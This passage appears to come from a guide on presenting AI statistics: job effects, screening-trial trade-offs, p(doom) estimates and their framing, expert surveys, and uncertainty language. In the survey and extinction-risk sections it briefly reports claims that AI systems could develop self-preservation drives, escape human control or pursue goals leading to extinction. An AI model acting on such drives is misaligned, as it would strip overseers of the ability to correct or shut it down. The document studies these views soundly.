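Comparisons over time also need matching units. The first versions of the study, in 2025, led with a relative decline of 13%, and later 16%, from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The 2026 version leads with 19%, from a simpler measure. Saying that the damage grew from 13% to 19% in a year mixes the two methods. By the simpler measure, it grew from 15% to 19%, which is still a clear increase. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the study's own summary, is a good model because its headline gives both the wide result and the narrow one, including the 19%.

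French data show much the same pattern. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more sharply since late 2022 in the occupations that AI can most easily assist or replace. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. The bank concludes that there has been no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

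Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a news article on the study, reports that by March 2026 permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds were down 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap of almost 21 points is close to the American gap of 21 points, between an 11% fall and a 10% rise. But one doesn't confirm the other, because the French figure counts people entering jobs and the American one counts people in them. Employment may hardly change when fewer people enter and fewer leave, and contract endings among young people in the exposed French occupations fell by 23%.

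The study also estimates that exposed occupations hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. In the headline of *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, Rahmoune (2026) wrote that AI "a détruit" (has destroyed) 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Most readers would take this to mean that 75,000 people lost their jobs, but the figure is an estimate of how many fewer contracts were signed. The headline also gives no total to compare the figure with and presents AI as the proven cause.

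The bank's "no discernible fall" deserves the same caution as the 12% in the Swedish trial. A difference that isn't statistically significant may be zero, or it may be too small for the data to detect. An optimist who counts the 12% as a benefit and the French result as proof of no harm is applying different standards to the two results.

### How to tilt a talk either way

Mixing formats is most misleading when the benefit and the harm fall on the same people, because the result looks like a fair comparison. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares another AI system with the first human reader of each mammogram. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the reader detected 7.54, but the AI would also have recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% against 5.5%.

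An enthusiast can say that the AI found 24% more cancers and raised recalls by only one percentage point, while a sceptic can describe the same results as 18% more recalls and fewer than two extra cancers per 1,000 women. In the same units, for every 1,000 women, the AI found about 2 more cancers and recommended recalling 10 more women. A second reader can overrule the first, so not all ten would necessarily have been called back. Many people would accept that trade and some wouldn't, but they can use those two numbers to decide.

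The same thing can happen across a whole talk. A cheerful speaker might say that AI helped Swedish radiologists find 29% more breast cancers, while the number of young Americans in work, in a very large sample, has slipped by just 2%. A gloomy speaker might say that AI found one more cancer per 700 women, while young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen 19% behind. The cheerful talk gives the benefit as a ratio and spreads the harm over a whole age group, and the gloomy talk does the reverse. The numbers in both are accurate, so a listener who heard only one talk couldn't tell that it was slanted.

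Mixing words with numbers can also bias a talk, sometimes in a way the speaker didn't intend. European Union guidelines define a "very rare" side effect as one that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, but Moore and colleagues report that people who read the phrase overestimated the frequency at least 400-fold. An expert who gives the benefits of AI in numbers and then calls a harm "very rare" to reassure people may well frighten them.

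Benefits and harms can be hard to compare even when they are given in the same units. Per 1,000 people, the Swedish benefit is 1.4 extra cancers found and the American shortfall is about 120 young workers, which makes the harm look about 85 times larger. But an early diagnosis might save a life, and a young person missing from one firm's payroll may be working somewhere else. The figures also cover different periods, and only the Swedish one comes from a randomised trial. Moore and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with painkillers that can cause both stomach bleeding and heart attacks. They converted both harms into an added risk of death, but acknowledged that this left out many other side effects and that nobody had tested the method on patients. Cancers found and jobs not offered have no such common outcome, so a speaker can give both as absolute numbers with their denominators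 and let the audience decide how much each matters.

### "90% unharmed" or "10% harmed"

Speakers who give benefits and harms in the same units still have to choose whether to say how many people are harmed or how many are not. "Ninety per cent of patients come through unharmed" and "ten per cent are harmed" describe the same result. Trevena and colleagues report that people often avoid risks when they hear outcomes described as gains, such as the chance of survival, and take more risks when they hear them as losses, such as the chance of death. The effect varies in real medical situations.

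There is a good argument for the negative wording when the subject is safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the structured arguments that developers could use to show that an AI system is safe enough to release. One example, a fragment of an argument about the risk that people will use AI for cyberattacks, has seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, developers would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. If they could manage only 98.6% for each, their confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 91%. The figures 99.3% and 98.6% look almost the same, but stated as doubt they are 0.7% and 1.4%, which shows that the doubt has doubled. Because the negative wording makes important differences easier to see when confidence is near 100%, an executive deciding whether to release a system should probably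 hear it first.

In a public talk, it's better to give both the positive and negative wording of each figure. A speaker who uses only the negative wording for harms will be tempted to use only the positive wording for benefits, and then the audience hears "10% harmed" and "30% helped" but never "70% not helped". It takes only a few more seconds to say "out of 100 people, 30 get better because of it and 70 don't, and 10 are harmed and 90 aren't." This gets tedious after the third statistic, which is a fair reason to use fewer.

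A picture can show both numbers faster than words can. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence to executives visually where possible, and Trevena and colleagues describe charts made of small human figures, with the affected ones in a different colour. The audience sees the ten and the ninety together, so the speaker doesn't have to choose which to say first. For the Swedish trial, the slide would need 1,000 figures, with one or two in the second colour.

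## Probabilities for events that have never happened

The Swedish results can be given per 1,000 women because doctors counted the cancers. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count, but many people still put a percentage on it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists figures from prominent people in AI, from above 0% for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Insiders call such a number a p(doom), and Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". That fairly describes where most of the numbers come from, although a hunch can still be worth hearing.

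Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, explain in a 2024 essay that every event is unique in some way, so the reliability of a probability estimate depends on how closely the event resembles past ones. The essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Coin tosses resemble each other almost perfectly. An insurer's estimate of the chance of a car accident might shift by 20% depending on which past drivers it is based on. Wars and treaties have much weaker precedents, and extinction by AI has almost none.

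Experts can sometimes make a good estimate of the probability of an event that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. AI accidents also vary in severity, but nobody knows a law that relates the frequency of minor ones, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, to the probability of the loss of human control.

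People who give a number anyway have to choose a reference class, multiply a chain of steps or ask others what they think.

### Choosing a reference class

One way to estimate the chance that humanity dies out this century is to count the centuries it has survived. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of chances it had, then divides the first by the second. That gives about 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%.

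Another way to choose a starting figure is to count how many species died out after meeting a cleverer one. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Someone who expects AI to become much cleverer than people could therefore defend a starting figure of 50%, about 1,500 times higher.

Neither reference class fits AI well. For nearly all of those 3,000 centuries, people had no technology that could have killed everyone, and only a species that survived could calculate its survival rate. As for species that met a cleverer one, mammoths didn't design the hunters who killed them, and rats and pigeons live successfully alongside humans.

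People who disagree about AI do start from these two points. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were worried. The worried participants were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and wars. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species.

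At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, these figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%.

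Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

### Multiplying the steps

Breaking the disaster into steps looks more rigorous than picking a reference class. The disagreements the Forecasting Research Institute found suggest four steps: AI becomes far more capable than people this century, some of these systems have goals that could lead to extinction, society fails to stop them, and they kill everyone. The probability of the disaster is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

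If each of four steps has a 40% chance, the product is about 3%. At 60% it is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Hardly anyone could justify giving each step 80% rather than 60%, but that choice roughly triples the result.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a competition essay, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates mainly argues that averages mislead when people's uncertainty about the steps covers several orders of magnitude. For example, if the three versions above are equally likely, their average risk is 19%, but the risk is 13% or less in two of them, and the worst version accounts for most of the average. Bates prefers to show the whole spread, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

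That is a good way to describe someone's uncertainty, but it is less clearly a reason to act on the lower number. A person who doesn't know which of the three versions is true faces a 19% chance of disaster, just as a person who picks one of three guns at random faces the average of the guns' risks.

The result also depends on which outcome is treated as requiring a chain of steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's findings noted that the worried participants began their summary by saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If survival requires four things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 41% and the chance of extinction is 59%. A speaker who quotes a probability calculated this way should therefore list the steps and say whether anyone looked for other ways the outcome could happen.

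### Asking people

In the most recent poll, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Adding the models to a list of experts would probably count the same human opinions twice. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' training, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

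The newest polls tend to cover people who already care about the subject, so the results reflect who was polled. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave an average of 50.5% before it started, on a question almost identical to Kauk's.

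The most quoted figures for AI researchers in general come from the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Its staff wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 replied. Different respondents received different versions of the question.

| What the researchers were asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
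| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 9%.

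Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for AI in general. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one of the three versions of the question, but mentioning a particular cause seems to have made extinction easier to believe. The mean for AI in general was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. A speaker could therefore choose 5%, 10% or 16.2% from this one survey, depending on which figure they preferred.

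Critics have focused on who replied, because the response rate was 15% and worried people may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

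Some sceptics also chose not to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because of how the questions were framed. There were probably too few people like him to move the median much. A bigger problem is the wording, which AI Impacts itself lists as a weakness. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone is alive, so a speaker who shortens the phrase to "extinction" changes the question. AI Impacts has some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

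A different kind of question can leave an audience with the opposite impression. In summer 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025), researchers at University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% of whom saw more benefits than risks in AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how they asked an open question about what worried people most and sorted the replies by hand. Only 3% put existential risk first, and the response rate was 4%. The 3% result doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts finding that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, because a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. Both results can be accurate, but an audience that hears only one of them will be misled.

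The Forecasting Research Institute sought more considered answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

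Months of argument changed few minds. Of the experts, 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to human survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material included seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. It is hard to know how many participants would have given a similar number without seeing those estimates.

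### Percentages and odds

The answer format partly determines the probabilities people give. In a survey included in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked the same pool of people the questions in another form. It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. Then it asked them to complete "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction from AI, it was 1 in 30 million.

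The institute had changed two things at once, so nobody can tell whether asking for odds or giving examples caused the difference. The examples probably mattered a lot. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents is thinking about very rare events, while someone asked for a percentage tends to give a whole number between 1 and 99.

The second set of answers isn't obviously better than the first. A 1 in 30 million chance of extinction from AI would be a hundred times lower than the chance of being killed by lightning, and few people who have studied the matter, even among the sceptics, would accept an estimate that low. The most likely explanation is that most of the graduates had no estimate until somebody asked for one.

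It is less clear whether experts do the same. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who hadn't. Both points are reasonable, and the effect was so extreme that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

But the format of a question affects AI researchers' answers too. When AI Impacts asked some of them for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When it asked others for the probability by certain fixed years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Since the format doubled the predicted wait, it could easily change a probability estimate too.

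### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They describe three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic: pointing to past cases, deducing the answer from a theory that both accept, or asking to be trusted. Human extinction from AI has no past cases and no theory comparable to the physics of asteroids, so forecasters can only ask for trust, which they normally earn through a track record.

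A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event becomes one in a hundred. The other forecaster is better, yet with the usual scoring rules it would take something like a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, before the scores were likely to show it. A person could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still overestimate rare disasters by a factor of ten thousand.

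They also suspect that these estimates tend to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) is seen as a sign of commitment. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to err on the high side.

Their last point is about legitimacy. A government that bans companies from publishing powerful models burdens people now, so it owes them a reason they can examine. Telling them that experts estimated a 10% risk doesn't give them such a reason.

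AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on how large the harms will be. The guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. AI Impacts also thinks its survey refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and for that purpose the exact percentage hardly matters. It recommends treating the survey's numbers as rough estimates.

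Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numbers more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. People who state their beliefs as probabilities can be held to them later, at least on nearer-term questions. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk can't confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary either.

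Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a percentage has no authority of its own, and that a speaker who says "10%, therefore ban it" has skipped the argument. But "nobody knows" doesn't mean "probably fine". Officials don't always need a precise number either. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which 61% of national security practitioners put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to keep America's lead in AI. They only had to say which side of a line the risk was on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise promotes ways of handling uncertainty that don't require experts to name a probability. (Disputed probabilities cause a separate difficulty when a speaker divides up her time, which belongs to the discussion of proportion.)

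### What the Olympiad forecast shows

The deadlines for some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have already passed. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. They also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, but GPT-4 had probably cost around $60 million to train. The experts' median forecast was $65 million.

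An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so one miss would prove little. But both errors were in the same direction, so the superforecasters probably expected AI to advance much more slowly than it did. Anyone who gave a low estimate of extinction risk because they expected slow progress should raise that estimate.

When the superforecasters in the tournament assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk more than quadrupled to about 1%, still only a third of the experts' 3%. The sceptics in the 2023 project expected very capable AI this century but still put the risk at 0.12%. They doubted the later steps, such as whether AI could kill everyone or would want to, and an AI's winning a medal in mathematics is no evidence about what it would want.

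The Olympiad result weakens the case that superforecasters are the safer guides on AI, but it doesn't show that the worried experts are right about extinction. The disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring its two groups closer together, and one of the best it found would close only about 5% of the gap.

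### Quoting a number

Evan Hubinger's estimate of September 2026 shows how quickly a number loses the details that make it meaningful. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and isn't clearly on track to have one. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), relaying the BBC's reporting, he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself.

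Shendruk quotes him correctly, but a few lines later gives his claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030". That shortens the period from ten years to about four, perhaps through confusion with Jacob Coxon's "end of the decade". On PBS, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased the post as "we think", which presented a personal opinion as Anthropic's. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps the number but adds "could", and a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

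Other people's estimates have similar problems. Shendruk's list gives Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a p(doom) of 10–25% and defines the term as the probability of human extinction. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction, but its summary gives no time period.

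A speaker who repeats such a number should therefore name the person or group behind it and give the question they were answering, including whether "extinction" meant only extinction. She should give the time span too, because 10% in ten years and 10% ever are very different claims. She should also state any conditions. Hubinger, for example, is worried about future systems and considers today's low-risk, and leaving that out wrongly makes him sound either overly alarmed about today's chatbots or inconsistent. She should say how widely other informed people's answers vary. If she can't find one of these details, she can say so. For example, Hubinger gives no upper limit for his ">10%", and he doesn't say in his post whether it assumes that development continues at the current pace.

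An expert can say all this in about half a minute: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thinks today's models are low-risk but worries about what comes next. In 2023, half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of AI causing extinction or a permanent loss of human power, with no deadline, at 5% or less, but some put it at 70% or more. In 2022, skilled forecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at under half a per cent. These are all judgments, and nobody has a way to measure the real figure."

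## Reporting how strong the evidence is and how far experts disagree

A probability on its own doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams and has to guess which will win might give each a 50% chance, the same as a fair coin has of landing heads. A glance at the league table could change the football estimate completely, while hardly anything could change the figure for the coin.

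How many experts agree is a separate question from how strong the evidence is. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors thought that stress and too much acid caused stomach ulcers. In the 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, showed that a bacterium caused most of them. Experts usually agree because the evidence is good, so it is sensible for outsiders to rely on them, but the doctors who blamed stress and acid had very little evidence.

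People giving talks on AI tend to mix up how likely harm is, how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. A speaker who says "Experts fear AI could wipe us out" hints at all three without committing to any. A sceptic can do the same by saying "there's no consensus that AI is dangerous", a statement about agreement that many people will hear as one about likelihood.

### How climate scientists grade a finding

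In a guidance note, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors one set of terms for likelihood and another for the state of the evidence (Mastrandrea et al., 2010). The main likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
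| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so a finding with a 95% probability is also "likely", and an author who uses the word commits only to the lower limit.

The confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and aren't probabilities. Authors choose one by judging how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is about the finding (low, medium or high).

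Two findings about tropical cyclones in the panel's 2021 report on the physical science show why the panel needs both scales. It judged it "likely" that the share of cyclones reaching the strongest categories had grown over the previous four decades, but had only "low confidence" in any long-term trend in the total number. Low confidence here means that the older records are too poor for anyone to tell whether the total has changed, not that it has probably stayed the same.

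The confidence scale combines evidence and agreement in a single grade, so a weak result that everyone accepts and a solid one that specialists dispute could both be rated "medium confidence". The guidance lets authors report the two separately. Combining them may not matter for most climate findings, because agreement has tended to follow the evidence. On AI, the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement differ often enough that speakers should probably always report them separately.

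### What readers make of "very unlikely"

A scale like this works only if readers understand it as intended, and mostly they don't. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed widely from the official ranges, even among volunteers who could consult the panel's table. They also varied with what volunteers already believed about climate change, so people can interpret a vague term to fit what they expect.

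Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Everywhere, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. When the researchers printed the range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", readers in all the samples came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

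If a speaker on AI uses only words to describe a nearly certain benefit and a remote catastrophe, and her listeners pull every term towards the middle, they will think the benefit less likely and the catastrophe more likely than she meant, however carefully she chose her words. They would make the opposite error with a speaker who thinks that a disaster is very likely and that cures for most diseases are very unlikely. Adding numbers to the words would remedy this and take only a second or two per claim.

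The IPCC's likelihood terms aren't much use for the rarest events, so a speaker on extreme risks needs to give numbers. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, including both the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction by AI and a chance of one in a billion. A government would treat those two risks quite differently.

### Saying that a figure is uncertain

Many speakers leave out uncertainty because they think admitting it will make audiences trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure on a topic such as global warming or immigration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range around it, and some read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. One experiment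 ran on the BBC News website with its readers.

People did notice the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the doubt came in words. "Between 3.7% and 4.3%" sounds like the work of someone who has measured something. "It could be somewhat higher or lower" tells the reader to worry without saying how much. (The numbers here are made up.)

That result should encourage a speaker who is quoting the Swedish screening trial or the payroll data on young workers. It is less certain to hold for forecasts about AI, because the researchers mostly used facts about the present, with fairly narrow ranges. An audience may not react as calmly to "somewhere between 0.1% and 50%".

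A range also leaves out some of the uncertainty. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Claudia Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) distinguish direct uncertainty, the margin of error around a number, from indirect uncertainty, which comes from weaknesses in the studies that produced it. A badly designed study with a million participants will have a narrow margin of error but may still be wrong.

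In autumn 2020, 2,140 Americans took part in two trials. Everyone saw a chart of how much eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on Covid. In the first trial, half of the 949 participants read that the evidence was high in quality or certainty, and the other half read that it was low. The "high" group rated the information's trustworthiness 4.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 in the "low" group. The "high" group also thought eye protection was more effective (4.64 against 4.16) and were slightly more likely to say they would wear it (3.85 against 3.47).

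In the two trials taken together, people who saw the label "high" did not differ detectably from people who saw no label, but those who saw "low" had less trust and less belief in eye protection. So people who hear nothing about the quality of the evidence react as though it were good. Grice would probably have expected this, since a cooperative speaker would mention it if the evidence were poor.

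Schneider and colleagues call this a dilemma, because honesty about weak evidence may put people off a measure that works. Speakers on AI face a partly different problem. If the label "low-quality evidence" makes a benefit seem smaller, it will probably make a danger seem smaller too, though the trials didn't test that. It can be right to discount a benefit, because small, poor studies often exaggerate how well something works, but it's much less obviously right to discount a danger that nobody has had a chance to measure. Someone who says that the evidence on extinction is weak therefore needs to add that there is also no strong evidence that it can't happen.

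### False balance

Leaving out the state of expert opinion can mislead an audience as badly as leaving out the state of the evidence, and journalists have sometimes done so by trying to be balanced. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35% covered both views but emphasised the human contribution. Climate scientists were not nearly so evenly divided. Maxwell Boykoff later found that by 2005 and 2006 American papers had largely stopped giving the two views equal attention.

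This practice is called false balance, and it can mislead readers even when they are told how many experts take each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. The experts nearly all agreed on some issues and were split on others. One group of readers saw only the counts, while another also saw a comment from one expert on each side. The readers who saw the comments perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling the settled issues from the contested ones. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy on the settled issues.

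They saw the full count, but it didn't protect them, presumably because a person giving reasons is more memorable than a tally.

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells the audience where most experts or most of the evidence stand while still reporting the dissent. Kohl and colleagues (2016) tested such statements in news stories with conflicting claims and found that they could reduce the uncertainty added by the conflict. A related technique, the consensus message, gives only the level of agreement. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on consensus messages about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but raised their own belief in the facts by only about an eighth of one.

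Messages about scientific consensus also increased support for AI in two preregistered experiments described in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). The experiments were based on the gateway belief model, in which people first revise their idea of what scientists agree on, and this then changes what they believe and which policies they support. "Socially good" AI is easy to support, so the result may not extend to more divisive uses. Still, a speaker who announces a consensus on AI can expect it to have some effect on the audience, presumably whether or not the consensus exists.

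### Where experts on AI agree and where they don't

Some questions about AI are settled. Criminals use it for fraud, and chatbots make things up. A debate with one speaker for and one against either claim would create false balance, as such debates did with climate change. Extreme risks are harder to present because experts disagree about them and about what the question is.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the whole world should treat the danger of extinction from AI as a priority, as it should pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, and so did the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

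The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk calls for making that risk a global priority, but it gives no probability and doesn't describe the evidence. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%, because even a 1% chance of losing everyone is very bad. The BBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", made this call for attention sound more like a forecast.

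The list of signatures shows that hundreds of serious people hold this view, which was worth knowing when others were calling the idea science fiction. But it doesn't show what share of experts would sign, because there is no count of those who saw the statement and declined.

A survey can show what share of experts hold a view, though the result depends on the wording. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked or had published in AI, and 111 took part. Some of their answers to his nine statements seem hard to reconcile with one another.

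| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

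The figures of 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them think both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. These views are consistent, since a person might put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, think it deserves a lot of work, and still think that others exaggerate it.

Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that could escape control. Field also asked how well people knew the main ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the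 way, such as staying switched on. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas.

He concludes that efforts to communicate AI safety should start with the basic concepts. That may be right, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them than people who consider the subject silly. The worried group was also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each group knew less than the other about part of the subject.

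The sample is small, with a 10% response rate. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. The finding that 42% thought very capable AI was too far off to worry about is probably the most out of date.

### Equal time and time by headcount

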